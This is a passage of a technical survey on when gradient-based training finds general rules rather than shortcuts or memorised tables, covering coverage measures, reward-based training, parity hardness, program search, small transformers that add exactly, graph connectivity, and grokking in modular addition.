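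Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that picks out such failures. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the data give to answer y for prompt x, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

for an answer drawn from the data. It is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower values are better. For N = 16, it is zero for Model A and 10% for Model B. The paper proves that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to succeed.

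The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a low average limits how often the ratio can be very large. For N above about 2.72,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

For Model B and N = 1,000, the formula gives an upper limit of 11.8%, close to the true 10%. But the divergence for a whole answer adds up over its words, so at 0.01 nats per word, a 1,000-word answer has a divergence of 10 nats. Using this limit, we would predict that getting the failure rate down to 10% takes about e^100 attempts, far more than anyone could make.

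The paper's main theorem gives a more useful guarantee. As training data increase, the best-fitting model's coverage improves at a rate that doesn't depend on answer length in this way, and improves faster for larger N. The table of frequencies from the eight-string example has good coverage despite its infinite expected loss. The strings it rules out make up only an eighth of the source, so its coverage profile is 12.5% for every N from 2 upwards.

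Chen and colleagues tested this with small models trained on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted how many problems a saved version of the model would solve in N attempts better than KL divergence did, so the version with the lowest divergence was not the best one to choose. In a second experiment, the final divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problems, but coverage stayed the same.

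Engineers usually can't measure coverage directly because they don't know the true probabilities of the data, so the paper suggests comparing saved versions of the model in a tournament. Its theory assumes that good answers occur reasonably often in the training data and that some setting of the weights matches the data exactly. The theory therefore explains how a model keeps access to solutions in the data, but not how it could find solutions that the data lack.

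### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it, for example by comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known result or by running tests on computer code. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training changes the weights to increase the expected reward:

J = Σ q(y|x) r(x, y)

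where r is the reward and the sum covers all possible answers. Nothing in this formula refers to the probabilities of a dataset.

Suppose people answer a question with correct solution A 60% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and wrong answer C 30% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model copies these percentages, including the 30% of mistakes. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model never gives C, no matter how it divides its answers between A and B.

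In practice, training doesn't treat A and B equally. If a model starts with the human percentages and gradient descent adjusts the three scores directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 raises A from 60% to 67.5% and lowers C from 30% to 22.8%. It also lowers B from 10% to 9.7%, even though B is correct. The model produces A more often, so the step raises A's score more than B's, enough to reduce B's probability.

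Many systems add a penalty for moving away from the starting model q₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is then

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

With β = 0.5, the model would give A 81%, B 13.5% and C 5.5%, so A would remain exactly six times as likely as B. Training then fits the model to a distribution again, but this distribution is built from the starting model and the reward rather than from a dataset.

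The two training methods are more closely related than they look. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that cross-entropy has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with one-word answers and an unusual reward. The correct next word earns 1/q, where q is the model's current probability for it, and every other word earns zero. The correct word comes up with probability q, so the two factors cancel:

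q × (1/q) × ∇ log q = ∇ log q

In this scheme, a word with a probability of 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000, which makes up for how rarely the model would choose it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so it doesn't compensate for how rarely the model would choose an answer.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives how much one step changes the probability of the token y that the model chose:

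Δq(y) ≈ η A q(y) Σ (1[j = y] − q(j))²

Here η is the learning rate, A is how much better the reward was than expected, and the sum covers every token j in the vocabulary. The bracket 1[j = y] is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.001, each success raises that probability about 80 times less than if it had started at 0.1. Successes are also 100 times rarer, so the probability rises about 8,000 times more slowly. Coverage therefore matters for what comes after pre-training, because rewards can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

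### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards can give a model solutions it didn't already have. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The score for a single attempt shows how reliable the model is, while allowing hundreds of attempts gives a better idea of which problems it can solve at all.

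Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes m attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Wu and colleagues use m = 128 and k = 64, so a problem that the model solves once in 128 attempts counts as half solved.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained on rewards solved more problems than their starting models when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when allowed many. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its reward-trained version at 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more reliable but reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

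A made-up example shows how the lead can switch from one model to the other. Suppose the starting model solves half the problems with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0.002.

| Attempts per problem | Before training on rewards | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 52% |
| 128 | 96% | 61% |

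One possible cause is that training makes solution B less likely. If A works on most problems and B is the only method that works on a few hard ones, favouring A raises the average reward but makes the model less likely to solve the hard problems.

However, a high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve a problem. In the AIME, a competition often used to test language models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Scores at very large k therefore mean little unless someone also checks the reasoning.

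*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics tests, the researchers saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

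A starting model can fail every attempt at a problem and still be able to solve it. One that succeeds 1.2% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It's also unclear what counts as a new ability when solutions are long. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It would find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will find the whole solution 36% of the time. Yue and colleagues could call this sharpening, because every step was already available, and *ProRL* could fairly call it a new ability, because sampling from the starting model would almost never have produced the complete solution.

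Sharpening must also involve more than making a model favour its own most likely answers. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested sampling methods that do this without any reward. One method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power above 1 and rescales the results. Across the questions in a test, a model was often more likely to be right when it gave its answer a higher probability. But among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently more accurate, and pushing a model towards them did not reliably improve its score. A checker therefore supplies information that the model's own probabilities don't contain.

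A model also doesn't need to start with a wide spread of answers to improve through reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues changed the reward implicit in cross-entropy to make some models more confident and others less so during pre-training. The models reached similar losses on text, but the more confident ones improved more in later reinforcement learning on mathematics. This is further evidence that a model's loss poorly predicts what it can learn next. It is consistent with the coverage result, because a more confident model can still give correct answers enough probability, and a flatter distribution may just spread probability over nonsense.

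Improvement on problems of a different form is a better sign of a general solution than pass@k. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained models on "what if" questions about computer code, which ask how a different input would have changed the result. Training on rewards also improved their answers to "what if" maths problems in ordinary language. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) took stories about what people think and want and made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". After the edits, models trained to copy example answers lost 17.1% and 14.1% of their accuracy in two comparisons, against 7.9% and 4.7% for models trained on rewards.

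Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this flexibility. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of fine-tuned models that ignored a deliberate change to one rule in a problem and used the familiar rule instead. On ordinary problems, a model that always uses the familiar rule earns the same reward as one that reads which rule applies. Training therefore favors reading the rule only if some of the training problems change it.

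## Whether gradient descent finds a general solution that exists

In the path-star task, training misses the correct solution because a shortcut removes the easier steps towards it. Some tasks have no easier steps. The best-studied example is parity with a hidden subset, where the learner sees strings of bits and has to work out whether certain bits contain an odd number of 1s, without being told which bits those are.

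### Parity and the missing signal

A small network can express the solution. If c is the number of 1s in the hidden subset, the XOR network from the first section extends to

output = max(0, c) − 2 max(0, c − 1) + 2 max(0, c − 2) − 2 max(0, c − 3) + …

The output is 0 when c is even and 1 when c is odd, and strings of n bits need at most n neurons.

Finding the subset is much harder, because a nearly correct guess is no better than a bad one. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one of the subsets changes one parity but not the other, which turns every agreement into a disagreement and vice versa. A network that has identified nine of ten hidden bits is therefore still right only half the time.

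The same fact makes the gradient almost useless. Let the label y be 1 for even and −1 for odd, let f(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the average of (f(x) − y)². The slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

average of f(x) g(x) − average of y g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. Only the second average depends on the hidden subset. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and because their parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to just the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the second average is therefore only about 2^(−n/2) times the size of g.

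With 30 bits and a g of about 1, that is 0.00003. Training estimates the slope from a batch of B examples, with a random error of about 1/√B. The batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings, for the signal to stand out from the error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the signal shrinks exponentially, and concludes that gradient-based training needs exponentially many steps under a reasonable model of how it works. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that in the 2017 paper's experiments, the network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 bits.

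Some hidden subsets are easier to find. Suppose the target is the average of the numbers at ten hidden positions out of 30. Each of those positions is correlated with the answer and the other 20 are not, so the gradient favours the right positions from the start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* that gradient descent on a simplified one-layer transformer recovers targets of this kind. After T steps, the excess loss is proportional to 1/T, and the trained model also works on many kinds of input outside the training distribution. The proof assumes unlimited training data and attention that depends only on position.

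Parity is easy for a different algorithm. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the strings 110 and 011 have odd parity and 111 has even parity:

s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 1
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. With 30 bits, 40 random examples are enough to identify the subset more than 99.9% of the time.

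### Two theorems about what training can learn

A weak signal in the average gradient does not prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on separate random examples. For example, suppose the bits are written as 1 and −1, and a network only adds up weighted inputs, with all its weights at zero. Its gradient on one example is −y times the input, where y is the label, so it is a copy of the input with its sign flipped when y is 1. Averaged over all examples, this gradient is zero whenever the subset has more than one bit.

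Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, proved that training fails under certain conditions. Their theorem uses a quantity called cross-predictability, which measures how strongly the possible targets are correlated with one another:

CP = average over F and F′ of [average over x of F(x) F′(x)]²

Here F and F′ are two randomly chosen targets, with outputs of 1 or −1, and x is a random input. For parity, the inner average is 1 if the two subsets are the same and 0 otherwise. CP is therefore 1 divided by the number of possible subsets. There are 161,700 possible subsets for 3 hidden bits out of 100, and about 17 trillion for 10 out of 100.

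If CP shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, a polynomial-size network cannot learn the targets in a polynomial number of steps in either of two cases. In the first, training follows the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, with a little random noise in each step. The noise can be exponentially small because the signal is too. In the second, each example can change only a limited part of the network's memory, for instance when each step updates only a few weights.

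In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon later proved a seemingly opposite result, that SGD can learn any class of targets that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and with practically the same accuracy. This includes parity, and it holds even with a small amount of noise in every step.

The theorems are compatible because the second uses a separate gradient for each example. Such a gradient can contain a complete copy of the example, which survives a little noise but not averaging with other gradients. Abbe and Sandon prove that the universal result fails if each step averages over a large enough batch of new examples.

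The second theorem also needs a very unusual network. Its starting weights make it work like a computer, so that SGD's updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The designer doesn't need to know the hidden subset, and for any polynomial limit on running time, one starting network can learn every task that some algorithm learns within that limit. But Abbe and Sandon say there may be no practical reason to train networks this way. The theorem shows that gradient descent can learn parity from specially chosen starting weights, but not that it would find Gaussian elimination from random ones.

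Learning parity can also require a larger network than computing it. Gaussian elimination may have to store n equations with n coefficients each, or about n² bits. Abbe and Sandon combine their result with a 2016 theorem by Ran Raz to show that a network with far fewer than n² connections can compute parity but cannot learn it efficiently.

An ordinary network failed in their experiment, as the first theorem suggests. They trained it from random weights on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black or white at random. Each picture was labelled by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, whereas Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 pictures to find the rule. The label depended on every square, but Abbe and Sandon argue from symmetry that the result would be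 the same if it depended on a hidden half of them.

They don't expect photographs to cause this problem. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is probably already weakly correlated with that pixel's colour, so gradient descent can strengthen that correlation.

### Shortcuts in logical deduction

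Useful correlations can also keep training from finding the general solution. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) studied BERT, an early transformer language model, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules, such as "Alice is kind" and "if Alice is kind, she is calm", and asks whether a statement follows. BERT's weights can be set so that it carries out the deduction correctly. The trained model was highly accurate on puzzles like those it had seen, but it did not learn the correct reasoning and failed to generalise to the whole range of puzzles.

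The trained model relied on statistical features of the puzzles. Some of these features come from logic itself. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so randomly generated puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Researchers could balance the puzzles to remove this feature, but the paper argues that there can be countless others, many of them extremely complicated, so removing them all is very difficult.

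As in the path-star task, the correct procedure has the lowest loss, but the shortcut is probably easier to reach because counting the rules improves predictions from the start.

### Searching for a program instead

If gradient descent cannot find a short rule, a direct search might. The simplest search tries every program in order of length until one fits the examples. It needs few examples, by the same reasoning as the minimum description length bound in an earlier section. But it takes far too much computation, since an alphabet of 128 symbols already gives about 10²¹ strings of ten characters.

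Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, used a language model to narrow the search. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. In their method, first called LLM-ERM and later LLM-PV, GPT-5 reads 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs. The method then runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the most accurate one, which is a form of Best-of-N sampling.

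The researchers compared this with transformers of one to two billion weights, trained on the same 200 examples. Some started from random weights, and others had already been trained on text or code. The table shows the best accuracy of each kind on new inputs of length 100, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Task | Trained from random weights | Fine-tuned | Program search with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
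| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 54.3% | 51.0% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51.3% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 51.6% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 58.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 60.3% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 code | 51.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |

Training on the harder parity task still failed with more data. A transformer with 75 million weights learned 100,000 examples perfectly but scored close to 50% on new ones. The earlier calculation explains why. With 10 hidden bits out of 100, the typical signal is about one part in four million, while the random error of an average over 100,000 examples is about one part in 300. With only three hidden bits, the signal would be about one part in 400, so training on 100,000 examples might well succeed.

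Singhal and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a form of SGD that updates one weight at a time. If N is the number of possible subsets and each gradient value has b bits of precision, the number of examples must be at least proportional to

√N / 2ᵇ

For 10 hidden bits out of 100, √N is about four million, but dividing by 2¹⁶ for 16-bit gradients leaves only about 64. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 100,000 examples were too few.

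The last two rows of the table show how much the search depends on GPT-5's suggestions. SHA-256 is a standard function for scrambling data. Python includes it, so a program that computes it can be very short. An exhaustive search would eventually find that program, but GPT-5 didn't, presumably because scrambled outputs contain no clue to where they came from. Singhal and colleagues take the result for "plus 47" as a sign that the method does more than recognise familiar problems. But accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% after a small change to a familiar rule, which suggests that familiarity still helped. On five ordinary datasets, including one on people's incomes, the method did about as well as standard techniques.

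Gradient descent also trained GPT-5, so this result does not simply show that program search is better. Two hundred parity examples were not enough for gradient descent to produce a network that computes parity, but training on a vast amount of other material had already produced one that could write the right program. The experiment therefore supports Chollet's proposal to combine program search with gradient descent better than it supports the claim that gradient descent cannot lead to exact rules.

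### Can a transformer learn to add exactly?

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never stops making mistakes. He argues that it approximates answers by interpolating between sums in its training data and never encodes the exact algorithm. An earlier section showed that two neurons can compute a carry without error, so the remaining question is whether training finds such a solution.

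A contest in 2026 produced many examples. Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Their models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, meaning weights and other adjustable numbers. He then set up AdderBoard, a public leaderboard with separate rankings for trained models and models whose weights people set by hand. The test has 10,000 random sums and ten special cases, such as sums with the longest possible chains of carries.

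By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained model on the board had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Both scored 100%. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters that also made no mistakes. *TinyAdder* is a hand-coded model with 9 parameters, though it is "pushing the rules" according to its own description.

Eight of the 19 trained models on the board had a perfect score. The other 11 scored between 99.03% and 99.999%, which fits Chollet's description. Their designers had little reason to keep training, because the contest requires only 99%. The perfect scores contradict the claim that a trained transformer always makes regular mistakes. A model that was wrong on more than 0.03% of random sums would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 10,000 right, though a perfect score doesn't prove that a model is never wrong.

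### What the parameter counts leave out

The difference between 10 and 62 doesn't reliably measure how much harder it is to learn a solution than to write one. AdderBoard counts a number only once, however many places in the network use it, and doesn't count fixed codes for the positions of digits. Zarechnev's count of 57 leaves out four constants that set those codes and six other numbers fixed at zero. A rival contest's rules, given in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, include numbers that stay fixed during training in the count.

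*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded model with 36 parameters, but its author says the count is 95 if you include every non-zero number and 28 if you allow more reuse. A parameter count also doesn't reflect how much information each number holds. This model needs 64-bit numbers because one of its internal values has to hold a complete sum of up to eleven digits, and the usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven.

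The network's design can also contain part of the answer. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, acknowledges that his design may be overfitted to addition. Zarechnev and his AI assistant did part of the search themselves, reaching 57 parameters through twelve successive design changes, many of them based on patterns in the weights of earlier models. He compares his model with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and attributes the difference in size to not knowing the solution in advance. By his calculation, the trained model is 1.43 times as large. It is 5.7 times as large as the 10-parameter model, so the ratio depends on which model is used for comparison and doesn't measure gradient descent alone.

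The 36-parameter model is a clearer example of a solution that a model can express but training may not find. It adds without carrying. Its attention layer multiplies each digit by the right power of ten, so a single internal number holds the whole sum. The model then writes the answer from left to right, choosing each time the largest digit that fits into what remains. Its author doubts that training could find this method, partly because the model's enormous output scores would make training unstable.

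### How small transformers learn to carry

Zarechnev's model writes its answer from the right, which makes carrying much easier. Suppose a column has digits x and y, and the model has written z below them. Then

x + y − z = 10 × (carry out) − (carry in)

Subtracting a column's written digit from the sum of its two input digits gives 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't. In 4357 + 8936, the last column gives 7 + 6 − 3 = 10, so the next column receives a carry. The written digits therefore record the carries, much as a chain of thought records intermediate results. Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter model passes carries through its own output.

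Two of its neurons detect carries, the same number as in the formula from the earlier section. When he allowed only one, the model got 60% of digits right. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* examined a different one-layer transformer and found that it ran separate computations for each digit in parallel. That transformer also had a high loss on one rare kind of sum.

Long chains of carries are rare in random data. A column passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so six such columns in a row occur one time in a million. Zarechnev therefore added extra sums with many carries to the training data. When their share started at 30%, about one run in ten learned to add perfectly. When he raised the starting share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, all three runs succeeded. The evidence is limited because he changed the share and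 the schedule together and tried the new setup only three times.

In a typical run, the model first gets 50% to 70% of the digits right but almost no complete sums. Its accuracy on complete sums then jumps to over 90% within a few thousand steps. Researchers have also studied this pattern in modular addition.

Even a perfect score on this test is little evidence of how a model would do on longer numbers. In Zarechnev's model, the codes for the ten digit positions lie on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and each code also includes a small number that rises from one position to the next. An eleventh digit would have the same angle as the first, so the model could distinguish them only by that small number, which would be outside the training range.

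Singhal and colleagues found the same weakness on other tasks when they trained transformers on inputs of length 10 and tested them on lengths up to 100. Accuracy was often good at length 10 but fell rapidly towards 50% on longer inputs. GPT-5's programs stayed accurate, and on tasks such as parity of three hidden bits they were perfectly accurate at every length tested.

### Graph connectivity and the choice of training data

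Training data can also determine whether a network learns an algorithm or a shortcut when the network can express both. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied graphs, which are sets of points called nodes with links between some of them. The task is to say whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

An exact method starts with a table A that has a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 1 for each node paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself gives A², whose non-zero entries are the pairs at most two links apart. Likewise, the non-zero entries of Aᵏ are the pairs at most k links apart. An attention layer can multiply three copies of its current table together, so each layer triples the distance covered, and L layers cover 3ᴸ links.

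The diameter of a graph is the number of links in the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can be right on every graph with diameter at most 3ᴸ. They also prove that if its weights are never negative, it must fail on some graph with diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Their experiments allowed negative weights, but two-layer models were still reliable only up to about 9 links, and three-layer models up to about 27.

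Ordinary training did not produce the exact method even where that method would have worked. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each pair had an 8% chance of a link, was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. The longest path in a graph made of two separate ten-node chains has 9 links, which is within the limit, but the model got almost none of these graphs completely right, and adding layers didn't help.

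The model had learned to predict whether two nodes are connected from how many links each one has. This usually works in a random graph, where most pairs of nodes with many links are connected. It fails when a graph has two separate groups and every node is linked to all the others in its group, because nodes in different groups have many links but no path between them.

Ye and colleagues show that if relabelling the nodes makes no difference, the weights of their simplified transformer split into a part that multiplies tables and a part that counts links. Both grow early in training because both help with easy pairs. After that, training on graphs with separate pieces discourages link counting, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Training on connected graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ encourages it, because multiplying tables, the exact method, cannot find the longest connections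 in these graphs, and only counting links can lower the loss on those pairs.

These long paths cause a problem with the loss as well as with training. When the data contain many of them, no setting of the model's parameters solves every example, and the setting with the lowest loss includes the shortcut. The model then makes mistakes on shorter paths that the exact method could have handled.

Removing the graphs that were too hard fixed the problem. When Ye and colleagues trained the simplified one-layer model only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, nearly all the weight went to the part that multiplies tables. The same approach worked for the standard two-layer transformer, with a maximum diameter of 9. The transformer generalised to separate chains and also did better on separate, fully linked groups. Including a small share of harder graphs in training did not harm the simplified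 model.

Removing too many graphs from the training data caused a different failure. A one-layer model trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 learned to find connections of two links but not three, although it could express both. The model did best when the training graphs included diameters up to the largest it could handle, but none larger.

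## Why training sometimes settles on a rule instead of a table

In the graph experiments, the shortcut raised the loss with the right training data. But no training set can rule out every lookup table, since a table of the training examples fits them perfectly. Most modern networks are large enough to hold such a table, yet many do well on new examples, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Networks that can memorise anything

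In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. They then trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used with the correct labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took at most a few times longer. The table shows results for two image networks and a plain network with three fully connected layers.

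| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels and weight decay | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 86.0% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network | 52.4% | 53.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks could also fit pictures made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million training pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

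Zhang and colleagues also proved that storing labels takes surprisingly few parameters. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can give any outputs at all for n examples of d numbers each. The network first combines the d numbers into a single number z that differs between examples. Suppose three examples have z = 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 5, 2 and 7. Then

output = 5 max(0, z) − 8 max(0, z − 1) + 8 max(0, z − 2)

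gives all three labels correctly. The second neuron is zero for the first example, and the third is zero for the first two, so each new neuron can correct one more example without disturbing the earlier ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough to store its labels. The small Inception network has 1.6 million.

The network trained on random labels reached close to 100% accuracy on its training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is evidence against the idea that training only ever reaches simple functions, which would make a network less flexible than its parameter count suggests. If training could reach only a small class of simple functions, accuracy on the training data would be close to accuracy on new data, which has to be about 10% when the labels are random.

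Bad solutions also exist when the labels are correct. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 correctly labelled photographs and 10,000 randomly labelled ones. Networks fit partly random labels perfectly, so this one would probably learn all 60,000 labels. It would then classify the 50,000 correctly, but its answers for the other 10,000 would match the true labels no more often than chance. A network trained only on the 50,000 could have the same weights, and the training loss would not penalize them, but ordinary training finds much better ones.

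Weight decay explains little of why training sometimes settles on a rule. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised test accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Inception and the plain network still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, though AlexNet did not. The researchers conclude that explicit penalties can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

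### From memorising to a rule in modular addition

A photograph classifier is too complicated for researchers to say exactly what rule it has learned. Modular addition is a much simpler task. It works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, and subtracting 113 leaves 17.

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind often learned the training examples perfectly, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improved. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network computes.

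Their transformer had one layer and more than 200,000 weights. It trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830 pairs, and was tested on the rest. Training used weight decay and made 40,000 passes through the training pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

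The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works, with 30 degrees between neighbouring hours. To add 9 and 5:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, represents 9 by the cosine and sine of A = 270°, which are 0 and −1. It represents 5 by the cosine and sine of B = 150°, which are −0.866 and 0.5.
2. The attention and middle layers combine these using two formulas from school trigonometry:

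   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.866

   These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same angle.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer, at angle C, the score

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This is a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.866 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock.

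With 113 hours, neighbouring angles are only 3.2 degrees apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network solves this by using several clocks at once. On a clock with frequency k, moving one hour turns the hand by k × 3.2 degrees. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up the scores. For 60 + 70, if the five clocks count equally, the scores are:

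| Possible answer | Frequency 1 alone | Five frequencies together |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −1.97 |
| 33 | 0.630 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59 with all five clocks. The cosines agree only at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

There is good evidence that the network works this way. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's computation, its accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the output scores with the formula lowered the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so the part of the scores that the formula doesn't capture was mostly noise. This is the strongest of the tests of a general solution described earlier. The rule covers only numbers from 0 to 112, but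 the task uses no others.

The network learned the rule gradually, even though its test accuracy improved suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked two other losses during training, one with only the five frequencies left in and one with only those frequencies taken out. Both changed smoothly, well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the trigonometric rule alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped in the last stage, when weight decay removed what the network had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, until then, noise from the memorised solution had spoiled the rule's answers on new pairs.

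### Why weight decay favours the rule

Once the network has memorised the training pairs, its training loss is close to zero, so finding the rule can hardly lower it further. Weight decay keeps the weights changing after that point. Nanda and colleagues found that in their set-up grokking did not happen without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation.

A simplified model shows how the penalty can replace a table with a rule. Suppose a network produces a score uv by passing a signal through two weights, u and v. The smallest penalty u² + v² that gives a score of s is 2s. If a table needs a separate pair of weights for each of N training examples, its penalty for a score of s on all of them is 2Ns. Suppose a rule's penalty is Cs, where C doesn't depend on N. If the network gets part of its score from each, shifting more of the score to the one with the smaller penalty for the same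 score always lowers the total. The table therefore disappears completely if N is larger than C/2, and the rule does if N is smaller.

Real networks share weights between stored examples, so this formula doesn't describe them exactly. But it fits an observation in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) that training on a larger share of the pairs tends to make grokking faster. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly treats modular addition as a competition between a generalising solution and a memorising one, and hypothesises that only these two kinds of solution matter for the loss.

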